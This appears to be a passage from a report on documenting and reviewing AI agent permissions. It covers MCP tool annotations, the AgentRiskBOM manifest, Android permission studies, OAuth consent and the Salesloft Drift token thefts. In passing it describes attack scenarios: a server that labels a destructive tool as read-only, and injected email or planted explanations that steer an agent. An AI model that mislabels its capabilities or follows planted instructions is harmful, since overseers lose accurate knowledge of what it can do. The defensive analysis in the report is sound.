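MCP's default values for tool annotations are cautious, so a tool without annotations should get the strictest treatment. But many servers omit the annotations, and the agent's software, which MCP calls the client, doesn't always apply the defaults.

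The client can't rely on the hints because whoever writes the server also writes them. An attacker can label a tool read-only and program it to delete files. If the client skips the confirmation prompt for read-only tools, the user won't get a chance to stop the deletion. An honest developer can also forget to update a label when the tool changes.

The current Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, applies this warning even to a tool's display title. But the protocol doesn't establish which servers deserve trust. A company that runs its own calendar server can reasonably use its annotations to decide when to ask for approval. If the server was found online, the same annotations deserve little more trust than advertising. The maintainers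 report that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installation as a sign of trust.

A client risks little by accepting an annotation that makes a tool look more dangerous, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. It should require other evidence before relying on an annotation that makes a tool look safer. Anyone who copies "read-only" from an annotation into a manifest should name the server as the source, so that later readers don't mistake the label for a tested fact.

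The maintainers say annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or isolation for anyone who needs a guarantee. An interest group at Model Context Protocol is considering six proposals to change the annotations. Some would label sensitive data or untrusted content, which would help clients notice dangerous combinations, although the labels would still come from the server.

### AgentRiskBOM

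AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a whole agent instead of one server. Its name comes from the software bill of materials, which might show that an agent includes a web browser library, but not whether the agent can send email without approval. Dutta and Moharir call this gap "capability opacity", which they define as the lack of a structured account of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and of what it can prove afterwards.

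Their file has ten groups of fields:

| Group | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version and importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version and where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, and who controls changes to them |
| Tools | Where each tool came from, its permissions, side effects and level of risk |
| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity and how long the agent keeps information |
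| Orchestration | Software framework, limits on steps, network access and isolation |
| Autonomy and authority | How far the agent acts alone, approval steps and emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory and whose identity passes between agents |
| Audit | Which prompts, tool calls, approvals and memory changes leave a log |
| Provenance | Who or what made the file, when, and links to other bills of materials |

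A person can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, which is better than leaving it out because a reviewer can see what still needs checking. Most of the office assistant's grants fit these groups. The saved calendar rule would go under approval steps and the memory file under memory, but the startup hook and nightly job have no obvious place.

Dutta and Moharir used the documentation of 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, to fill in a file for each one. All 13 files passed the automatic format check, and average field completeness was above 75% for each of the three types of agent. This is evidence that one format can describe quite different agents.

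They also compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of bill of materials on 16 dimensions, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14. The bills of materials for software, AI and machine learning scored 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively.

The gap is real, since a list of software packages was never meant to show an agent's permissions. But its size means little, because Dutta and Moharir chose the dimensions themselves. Thirteen of the 16 describe things their format was built to record and the older ones leave out completely. With more dimensions on training data or software licences, the older formats would have looked much better.

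In another test, they made up to three random changes to each agent's file, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. This is roughly the result you'd expect, since every change was in a field that the format already records. A company could still use the program to hold up a new version of an agent until someone reviews its added permissions. But the program would miss a key that a developer drops into a project folder, because doing so doesn't change the manifest. Catching that requires comparing the manifest with the running agent.

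AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score, which depends on factors such as its autonomy, its most dangerous tool and the sensitivity of its data. To check the score, Dutta and Moharir wrote a second formula with different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 where 1 would mean identical rankings, but they gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. A "Moderate" label from one formula is therefore not enough reason for a company to approve an agent. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not to certify agents.

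The largest gap in the evidence is that no overseers took part in the study. It doesn't show that a security reviewer with an AgentRiskBOM file would find a dangerous grant faster, or more often, than one with ordinary settings files. Researchers could test this fairly simply by planting excessive permissions in several agents, giving half the reviewers the manifest and the other half the original settings, and counting how many of those permissions each group found.

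### Other bills of materials

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an Agent Bill of Materials that would list the model, its prompts, its starting memory and the permissions of each MCP server. The memory would be stored as a fingerprint, which would show whether the memory had changed but not what it contained. The proposal is still a concept and comes with no working tool.

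*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) describes a "Semantic MCP-BOM", which covers one MCP server in more detail. It records each tool's description, its risky inputs (such as an unrestricted recipient field), and whether the tool supplies sensitive data or sends data elsewhere. From this file, a program found four common design mistakes with moderate success (an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean it found every mistake and raised no false alarms). Two other mistakes, in which data moves from one tool to another or from an image into a tool, didn't show up reliably in the file, and finding them required records of the tools running.

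*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses CycloneDX, an existing format for bills of materials, to list the skills an agent depends on, so companies could read the list with software they already have. The paper's tool also checks each skill's code against the skill's declared capabilities before installation. In a test on 540 skills, 270 of them malicious, the tool raised no false alarms and, based on its reported scores, missed about 20 malicious skills.

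Wang and colleagues also use their AgentFlow graphs to generate bills of materials. Of these formats, theirs comes closest to recording combinations.

| Proposal | What one file covers | Does software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | One MCP server | Yes |
| *SkillGuard* | One skill | Yes |
| Hao and Tan | One MCP server | No |
| Bhardwaj | All the skills an agent depends on | Partly, through a check before installation |
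| Wang and colleagues | One agent program | No |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | One agent | No, it is only a concept |
| Dutta and Moharir | One deployed agent | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | One agent | Yes, but only as a proposed design |

The two enforced manifests that researchers have built each cover a single component. Zhao and colleagues propose enforcing a manifest for a whole agent by giving the agent no way to request anything the manifest doesn't list. An agent whose manifest didn't mention the network, for example, would have no network function to call. This would require a new operating system, and most companies will have to rely on existing software for some time.

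### One manifest per component or one per agent

A manifest for each component is easier to produce. The developer of a calendar server knows what the server needs, and can write this down once and distribute the file with every copy. Software can enforce the manifest at the server's boundary, as AgentBound does, without any information about the rest of the agent.

But the developer can't know who will connect the server, with which account, or what other tools the agent will have. The same mail connector reaches one mailbox with an employee's credential and perhaps hundreds with an administrator's. A tool's manifest also stays the same when combining it with another tool makes the two dangerous. The MCP maintainers likewise consider risk a property of the whole session rather than of any one server.

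Component manifests also leave out grants that don't belong to any component. For the office assistant, they could cover the mail, calendar and drive connectors, the web tool and the shell, but no vendor could have described the employee's startup script, the instructions in the nightly job, the contents of the memory file, the saved rule or the developer's forgotten key. Those are five of the eleven grants, and every dangerous pair that the review found includes at least one of them.

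Only a manifest for the deployed agent shows all of its granted capabilities together. It takes more work, because somebody at the company has to write it and keep it current. It is also harder to enforce, since the mail service, the shell and the scheduler each check their own requests and no single program controls all three.

A company can use both kinds, letting component manifests enforce limits wherever the software supports this and building the agent's manifest from them. Whoever builds the agent's manifest would replace each component's general capabilities with the actual account, folder and address. They would then add the grants that no component declares and check the complete file for dangerous combinations. If two sources disagree, as when an annotation labels a tool read-only but the credential can delete files, the manifest should record the broader access until someone has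 tested it.

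## Showing a permission list to people: what Android research found

A manifest of the office assistant's eleven grants helps an overseer only if they read and understand it. Android was the closest large test of whether ordinary people read and understand such lists. For years, anyone installing an Android app first saw a list of the permissions it requested, which the operating system then enforced.

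### The list before installation

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes how the list worked in 2011, by which time people had downloaded apps from Google's store more than six billion times. Developers declared which of Android 2.2's 134 permissions their apps needed. An app's first page in the store had a description, reviews and a "Download" button, which led to a second page with the permissions. Each permission had a small label, such as "Full Internet access", under a larger category heading, such as "Network communication". A longer explanation appeared only if the person tapped the label. The person could accept all the permissions or cancel the installation.

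The list was nearly complete, but even someone who read every line could underestimate what an app could access. Permissions that Google considered harmless stayed hidden until the person tapped "See more", and some access needed no permission at all. Felt and colleagues found that any app could view or change the phone's photo library. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) describes later research in which apps could obtain sensitive data through other apps, without holding the Android permission that normally protects it.

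### How many people read and understood it

A warning can fail because people don't notice, understand or believe it, because they don't care, or because they carry on regardless. Felt and colleagues ran two studies in autumn 2011 to test whether people noticed, understood and acted on Android's permission list.

The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps in the United States and Canada. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% ticked "permissions". People can misremember or exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also watched 25 users in the San Francisco area install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. They noted whether each person mentioned or tapped the permissions, and afterwards asked what had been on the page. Of the 24 people they could count,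 4 (17%) had looked at the permissions, 10 knew the list existed but hadn't looked, and 10 didn't know it was there. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but it is reassuring that the two methods gave similar results.

Three of the people who knew about the permission list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed such a list, and one participant had gradually lost her concern about location access because so many apps requested it.

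The survey tested understanding with three questions per person, drawn at random from a set of 11, about what a permission would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, only 8 (2.6%) got them all right. An answer counted as correct only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong ones. By this standard, 21% of answers were correct, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged how far it went. That is still a serious failure, because an overseer usually needs to know how far a grant goes.

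In the laboratory, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average got 39% right. When then asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Eleven thought their app could send texts when it couldn't. One of them had some experience writing Android apps, but he didn't know whether Android had a separate permission for texting and decided that other permissions probably covered it. Readers can't learn anything from a permission's absence from a list unless they know it could have been there.

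The share of people who reported acting on the list depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the survey, 56.7% said they had ever decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where the researchers asked for details, 5 of 25 participants (20%) could describe doing so. The laboratory figure is probably more accurate, because the survey respondents had just taken a quiz about permissions. One of the five couldn't explain any of their own app's permissions correctly, so refusing an app didn't require understanding the list. Only 2 of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them fairly well and cancelled an installation because of them.

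Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users at about the same time and found that people generally read the permission screens but didn't understand them, according to *Users Comprehension and Behaviour Study on Android Permissions* (Abu Bakar, 2016). This result is more encouraging about attention, perhaps because an interview about permissions gives people a reason to look. Abu Bakar later put several of Felt and colleagues' questions to 117 people recruited through Facebook. This time 40% said they paid attention to permissions, but only 48.2% knew that "Full Internet access" let an app send information to its own server, compared with 41.3% in the earlier survey.

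People's reports of their own caution may be unreliable. Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication*, gave 60 people tablets with a working imitation of Google's store. Almost 80% said they had refused an app over its permissions in real life. In the experiment, participants looked at the permissions before only 7% of installations, and one person abandoned an installation. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because participants here had to press a button to see the list.

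### Access that nobody saw

The permission list Android showed before installation didn't distinguish an app that checks a phone's location once, while its owner is looking at a map, from one that checks it all night, because both can hold the same permission. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android to record each time an app used a protected resource. Thirty-six people used the modified phones as their own for a week.

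The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75.1% of them, the person had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Many requests were trivial, such as checking whether the phone was online. But apps obtained a location, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, about 213 times an hour for each person. Android had a warning icon for location, but it appeared only when an app used the GPS sensor. Apps usually worked out the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests.

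At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had made a sensitive request, told them what the app had asked for, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see running and 43% of requests from apps they couldn't. The most common reason for objecting was that the request seemed irrelevant to what the app did. For example, one participant had no idea why an alarm clock needed a location.

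These refusals had no consequences for the participants, since no app stopped working, and some people may have misjudged what an app needed. The 35% is therefore a better measure of how often apps surprised people than of how often apps harmed them.

Wijesekera and colleagues interpret the surprise through *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Likewise, a weather app has an obvious use for a person's location, but a card game usually doesn't.

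The employee would expect the office assistant to search the mailbox for a convenient meeting time, but probably wouldn't expect the nightly job to go through it and save notes about colleagues' health. The permission to read mail covers both uses, and an inventory that records only the access doesn't distinguish them. Each entry should therefore also give the grant's purpose. The office assistant's eight-field manifest has no field for this.

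### Asking at the moment of use

In 2015, with Android 6.0, Google replaced the list with requests that appear while a person is using the app. Apple's iPhones had worked this way since 2012. According to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, the studies by Felt, Kelley and their colleagues motivated the change. A person who taps an app's camera button now sees the app's request to take pictures and record video, so the reason is usually obvious.

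Wijesekera and colleagues had already pointed out that when a phone asks only the first time, someone may approve a request because it makes sense at that moment, and the app can then use the same access in the background for something else. Asking every time would interrupt people too often, because apps obtain sensitive data several times a minute. The researchers suggested that software learn each person's preferences and ask only about requests that would probably surprise that person. Their models predicted participants' answers moderately well, scoring 0.7 when the screen was on and 0.8 when it was off, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

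The new requests were better timed but not much easier to understand. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 Android and iPhone users the requests and asked what each would allow. Only 6.1% identified the scope of every permission group they saw. The wording often described less access than the request granted. Only 23.5% of Android respondents realised that Android's request to "make and manage phone calls" also let an app read the phone's unique identification number. More than a third of respondents overestimated the camera permission, thinking it let an app read old pictures as well as take new ones.

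The change also left people with two permission systems at once. To keep older apps working, Android continued to grant them everything at installation. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 phones in 2018 and found at least one such app on 61.8% of them. That figure may not hold for everyone, because the phones belonged to people who had chosen to install a permission checker. In their survey, 38.3% of Android users wrongly expected such an app to ask again later.

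People accept most Android permission requests. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, 157 people accepted 84% of requests over six weeks. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found almost the same result among 1,719 people in ten countries and territories, who refused 16.7% of requests over 30 days. They used their own phones and were asked about many of their decisions straight afterwards.

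People refused 12.2% of the permission requests they expected and 26.9% of those they didn't, which fits contextual integrity well. But they were poor at predicting which permissions an app would need. When Cao and colleagues asked them at installation, the rate of correct predictions ranged from 7% for phone access to 20% for location.

Refusals fell from 15.4% to 7.1% when the app gave an explanation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of permission, the person and the app. But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better decisions, and explanations are a poor safeguard if they persuade people even when they are inaccurate. The app's developer writes the explanation, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which many explanations mentioned only basic access while the app requested more.

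### Limits on time, dashboards and automatic removal

People often want to grant access only temporarily. Cao and colleagues' participants would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases where they allowed access. Android 10 let people limit location access to when they were using the app, and participants with that version chose this for two-thirds of their location grants. Android 11 added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera.

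Android 12 added a privacy dashboard, a timeline of which apps have recently used the location, camera and microphone. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (Hong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more informative version. Developers would have to choose a purpose for each use of data from a fixed list, such as "location for advertising", and state whether the data was for the app itself or for another company's code inside it. A home screen would then show how apps were using sensitive data and point out especially invasive apps. Because the purposes are in a standard form, software could also compare the stated purposes with what the app does.

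Like other monitoring, a dashboard informs people after an app has acted. Wijesekera and colleagues note that this helps most with actions people can reverse, and nobody can take back a location that an app has already disclosed.

People rarely go back to withdraw access. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) surveyed 309 phone users in the United Kingdom, and 57.9% had never removed a permission after granting it. They saw no reason to, didn't know how or hadn't thought of it. Since Android 11, the system has reset sensitive permissions for many apps that their owners haven't opened for a few months. This is a sensible default because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It would work less well for an agent if the software counted any activity as use. The office assistant's nightly job would then count, and the assistant would keep its mail and calendar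 access long after the employee had forgotten about it.

### Wording, grouping, order and timing

Felt and colleagues recommend that permission labels describe risks instead of resources, because people who knew every word in a label still couldn't work out what might go wrong. This is hard to do well. They suggest replacing "Full Internet access" with "use your data plan", which is easier to understand but leaves out a more serious risk, that the app can send personal information to someone else.

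The evidence on better wording is mixed. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* reports that Kelley and colleagues found no improvement in comprehension even with simplified displays, but Wijesekera and colleagues cite studies in which extra privacy information and personal examples helped people choose apps with fewer permissions. Both findings could be right, since people can presumably make a better choice between two apps without fully understanding either.

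Chamseddine and Candea (2012), in *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User*, argue that some of Android's permissions were too broad and others too technical. A weather app that needed one server had to request access to the whole internet, while an app for internet calls listed permissions such as "send sticky broadcast". They propose splitting the broad permissions, for example by naming the websites an app can contact, and merging the technical ones into services that people recognise, such as acting as a phone. The same approach would suit the permissions for an agent's shell.

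Merging permissions under a heading is risky because people read the heading and skip the details. In Felt and colleagues' survey, the permission to call phone numbers came under "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (31.8%) as thought it let an app place calls (35.3%). The researchers still recommend keeping headings because they reduce the number of warnings on the screen, but they want more accurate ones. For the office assistant, a heading such as "Can send information outside the company" would group mail, calendar invitations, web requests and the shell, which headings named after products would separate.

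The screen should list serious grants first. Felt and colleagues would hide permissions with no clear risk, because people who see warnings about harmless permissions learn to ignore the rest. A company should hide a grant only after checking how it combines with the others, since a grant like the saved calendar rule can look harmless by itself. A security reviewer also needs the complete list, so the shorter screen should link to it.

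Since people struggle to draw conclusions from what a list leaves out, the screen should state a few important limits directly. "It can't change files on the shared drive" would be useful, provided someone has tested it, because the agent might be able to get around the connector through the startup script.

The best time to show a grant depends on what the person can still decide. Momenzadeh and colleagues put a privacy rating of one to five padlocks beside each app while people were still comparing apps. Overall, they report more cautious choices than in Google's store. Average privacy ratings differed significantly for games and photo apps but were almost identical for weather apps. The result is also weaker because they compared their participants with the store's ordinary customers instead of a matched group without padlocks. Wijesekera and colleagues recommend a visible sign while background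 access is happening.

Applied to three of the office assistant's grants, these lessons might produce the following:

| No. | Manifest | Wording for the employee | When to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fetch web pages | Reads any web page without asking you. It can also send text from your mail or files to a website by putting that text in the page's address. | During setup, and in a regular list of the sites it has contacted |
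| 6 | Run shell commands | Runs programs in the project folder. They can open the customer database and send records to anyone on the internet. The assistant asks you before each command. | During setup, and beside each request to run a command |
| 10 | Skip approval for calendar changes | Changes your calendar without asking you, even at night. It can invite people outside the company and put text from your mail or files in the invitation. | Before the employee saves the rule, and every few months afterwards |

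The new descriptions are much longer than the old ones. Felt and colleagues never saw a participant read Android's long explanations, so the company should probably write only a few descriptions like this and collapse the other grants. It can easily test the descriptions by asking a few employees a question like the one about text messages: "Could the assistant send a customer's address to someone outside the company without your knowledge?" If they get it wrong after reading the screen, the wording needs more work.

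### From phone apps to agents

Someone who wants a coupon app treats the permission list as an obstacle, whereas a security reviewer has time to read it, can look up unfamiliar terms and may have to answer for a mistake. The finding that 17% paid attention is therefore weak evidence about reviewers. It is more relevant to employees who use the office assistant and want to get on with their work.

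The findings on comprehension probably carry over to agents better. When Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 19 app developers, some were unsure what certain permissions covered, so they requested several to be safe. Others found that third-party code had added permissions they didn't expect. People reviewing an agent's permissions face less familiar terms, and new tools arrive constantly.

A list can still protect people who never read it. Six of the 25 participants in Felt and colleagues' laboratory study had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles, and the researchers hoped that a knowledgeable minority might warn everyone else. Because Android apps declare their permissions, researchers could also find apps that requested more than they used. A company can arrange similar protection by having one competent person read the full list of an agent's capabilities and explain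 the serious parts to colleagues. The Android evidence is therefore a strong reason not to rely on every user reading a complete list, but it gives little reason to do without one.

Permission requests at the moment of use are less reliable for agents than for apps. An app's code normally links a request to a feature, so a person can learn what to expect, though Cao and colleagues' participants still hadn't expected 28% of the requests they answered questions about. The office assistant's model selects its actions afresh each time, and a stranger's email can influence the selection, so an employee who has approved twenty sensible messages has learned little about the next one.

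Agent skill files also differ from Android permissions in how they are enforced. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) treats the file that describes an agent's skill as a notice comparable to Android's permission prompts. The comparison is useful for studying whether people understand the file, but software rarely enforces such a file, so a person could understand it perfectly and still be wrong about the skill.

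Explanations also need more care with agents, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any action, including one that an attacker has planted. The software around the agent has a record of what the person asked for, which a phone usually doesn't, so it could show that request beside the proposed action. If the employee asked for a summary of the month's invoices and the assistant now proposes a payment, the employee can compare the two without relying on the model's explanation.

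## Connecting accounts through OAuth

The office assistant's first four grants come from its mail, calendar and drive connectors. The employee approved each connector once, on a consent screen from the company that hosts the account. The employee sees almost nothing of what happens in OAuth after that screen.

### From consent screen to revocation

Connecting the mailbox involves the employee, the assistant's software, the connector's server and an authorisation server, which signs the employee in and issues tokens. The table follows the sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), with renewal and revocation added.

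| Stage | What happens | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The software calls the connector's server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes the call needs. | Perhaps a "Connect" button |
| Consent | The software opens a browser page at the authorisation server and requests those scopes. The employee signs in and accepts or cancels. | The assistant's name and a description of each scope |
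| Exchange | The browser carries a one-time code back to the software, which swaps it for an access token and often a refresh token. | A message that the account is connected |
| Use | The software attaches the access token to every call. | Nothing from OAuth, although the assistant may ask before it sends mail |
| Renewal | When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one. | Nothing |
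| Revocation | The employee removes the assistant on the mail provider's account page, and the authorisation server stops renewing its access. | The assistant disappears from that page |

An access token usually works for anyone who has a copy, so many services make it expire within hours. A refresh token can last for months or years. It lets the nightly job read mail while the employee is asleep, which is why the manifest gives no end date for the mail grants even though each access token has one. The software can ask for a refresh token by adding a scope called `offline_access`, but few people would recognise that name as permission for the software to act while they are away. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after MCP, expects refresh tokens to matter more as agents keep working long after a person's last instruction.

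Some connections have no consent screen. MCP makes authorisation optional, and a server running on the employee's computer normally takes its credentials from environment variables.

### What people remember granting

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared what people remembered about connected apps with what was on their accounts. They first asked 432 Google users whether they had ever given an outside app access to their account, and 52% recalled doing so. Of these users, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of connected apps. The researchers then asked about each person's newest app, oldest app and one chosen at random.

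Many people had forgotten connecting apps to their accounts. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure" in the first survey, 52 (55%) had at least one app connected. Of the 143 participants with connected apps, 33% couldn't recall authorising at least one of the apps they were asked about, and 49% hadn't known that at least one of those apps could access their account data.

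Participants' worries didn't match the apps' access very well. They worried more about apps seeing their "personal info" than about apps that could change their email, calendar or stored files. Some trusted an app because the request came through Google. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one participant wrote, although there was no partnership. An employee could easily make the same mistake about a connector in an agent's official directory.

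Of the people who had connected apps, 43% wanted to remove at least one after looking through them. The odds of wanting to keep an app were about six times higher if the person had used it in the past month, and also about six times higher if they thought its access benefited them. Yet about 80% said they rarely or never reviewed their connected apps.

About half of the 214 participants said they would now change their settings. Balash and colleagues didn't check whether they did, and caution that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The participants were also younger than the general population, and all had agreed to install an extension that read their account page, which the most cautious people might have refused.

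### Scopes broader than the task

One of the permissions in the study was "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". The office assistant needs to read and send mail, but not permanently delete it. If its connector held this scope, the manifest's entries for reading and sending mail would describe the job correctly but omit the credential's power to delete mail permanently.

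People often couldn't grant only some of the permissions an app requested. Google had announced finer-grained consent in 2018, but when Balash and colleagues checked in September 2021, Dropbox, Zoom and the popular workplace apps they looked at still required people to accept all the permissions or none. On Google's account page, people could reduce an app's access only by removing the app. Of the participants with apps, 61% thought at least one permission was unnecessary, and 52% wanted to change what at least one app could access. Google's screens may have improved since then.

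*OAuthHub* (2026) tested a narrower alternative, in which a hub the user controls limits what an app receives. Participants considered ordinary and restricted versions of requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood that the ordinary requests would give the app full access to the data concerned, and more than 40% were more likely to refuse these requests than the restricted versions.

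That is far better comprehension than researchers found with Android's permission lists. The question was probably easier, since people only had to recognise whether access was full or restricted, and the study had drawn their attention to it. People also lose nothing by refusing a request in a survey. Still, the result suggests that people can use a consent screen sensibly when it offers them a real choice.

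A scope can also expand after someone has agreed to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists silent changes to a scope's meaning among developers' common mistakes. The inventory should therefore record each scope's name and a plain description of what it allowed on the date of the check. The description is also useful because a scope's name reveals little about the consequences of a particular tool call.

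### Access that outlasts its use

The apps in the study by Balash and colleagues had held access for an average of 285 days, and one had held it for 2,519 days, almost seven years. Participants hadn't used about one in five of the apps recently, or didn't know when they last had. Several people had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised to find it still connected to their Google account. Deleting the app hadn't notified the authorisation server, which continued to accept the app's tokens.

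An agent's account connections can stay active after its software is removed, so an employee who uninstalls an office assistant still has to revoke its refresh tokens at each provider.

Balash and colleagues suggest ending access automatically after a period without use, and notifying the account when someone deletes a connected app. Among their participants, 59% wanted to reapprove their apps once a year and 29% once a month. One asked to see when they had last used an app and when the app had last used their data. Showing both dates would be especially useful for an agent, because a wide gap between them would reveal a nightly job that was still running after it was no longer needed.

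### Grants scattered across services

Each provider's account page lists only the connections to that provider. If the office assistant's mail and calendar are with one company and its shared drive is with another, the employee has to check two pages, and neither shows that the assistant could email a file from the drive. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, somebody has to revoke access service by service when an employee leaves.

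Company records are also incomplete. An employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and personal agents with access to work apps don't appear in the console where a company manages its agents, according to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026).

Scattered records are a bigger problem if people understand an agent mainly through what they can see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that they often do. People also cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A list of connected apps doesn't help much with any of these.

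### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A theft in August 2025 showed how much depends on connections that people have stopped thinking about. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took Drift customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data and search it for passwords and keys. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected,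 CyberScoop reported.

The tokens were genuine, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or get a new approval from anyone. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but didn't at first tell them that attackers had stolen tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens the same day.

Google initially described the theft as limited to Salesforce. On 28 August it reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Companies that had checked only their Salesforce connection now had to check every other service they had connected to Drift.

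Victims had to find every service they had ever connected to Drift, search each service's logs for the attackers' activity, and work out which other credentials were in the stolen data. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its own investigation. The attackers first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare learned of the problem six days later and reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

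Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not just Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. It also searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

A complete list of Drift's connections would have saved victims time in August, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft. It also wouldn't have included the 104 tokens, which were in ordinary support messages, much as the office assistant's database key is in a project folder. Cloudflare recommends giving outside services as little access as possible and restricting the internet addresses they can connect from. An address restriction might have stopped the attackers from using the stolen tokens on their own machines.

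### Asking for less at a time

With incremental consent, an agent starts with a few scopes and asks for more when it needs them. The current MCP rules, published on 28 July 2026, support this. If the office assistant has permission only to read mail and tries to send a message, the connector's server should refuse and name the missing scope. The software then opens a new consent screen. The employee has just asked for a message to be sent, so the reason for the request is fairly clear.

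Under these rules, though, access tends to grow. When the software asks for a new scope, it should also ask again for all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it may need later. The procedure has no step for giving up a scope. After a year, the assistant could hold every scope it had ever needed, even those it had used only once.

The first request for access can also be too broad. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if a server doesn't name the scopes a call needs, the client software should request every scope on the server's published list. The rationale is that general-purpose software can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the authorisation server and the user can decide during consent. This rationale is weak if the consent screen offers only "accept" and "cancel", because the user can't approve some scopes and refuse others. Under the same guidance, developers should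 keep the published list short, but if a developer doesn't, everyone who connects to the server can be asked for more access than the call needs.

It is hard to tell how many connectors follow this advice. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, but downloads only measure the protocol's popularity. MCP's rules on choosing scopes mostly use "should", so a connector can comply with them and still request more access than it needs.

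### Detailed authorisation requests

Even a narrow scope is usually only a name, with no room for details such as who may receive a message. RFC 9396, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets software send a structured description of the access it wants. Its examples include permission to make one payment of a stated amount to a named recipient. For the office assistant, a request to send mail only within the company might look like this:

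```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "office_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient_domains": ["example.com"]
}]
```

The standard defines the `type` and `actions` fields, and the mail provider would define `recipient_domains` for its own service. The consent screen could then show the employee that the assistant may write only to colleagues, and the mail provider would reject messages to anyone else. This would remove one of the assistant's four ways of sending data outside the company. The details could also go straight into the manifest's destination field.

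RFC 9396 relies on the provider to define the fields, explain them on the consent screen and enforce them. MCP's authorisation rules aren't based on RFC 9396, so connectors may not support it.

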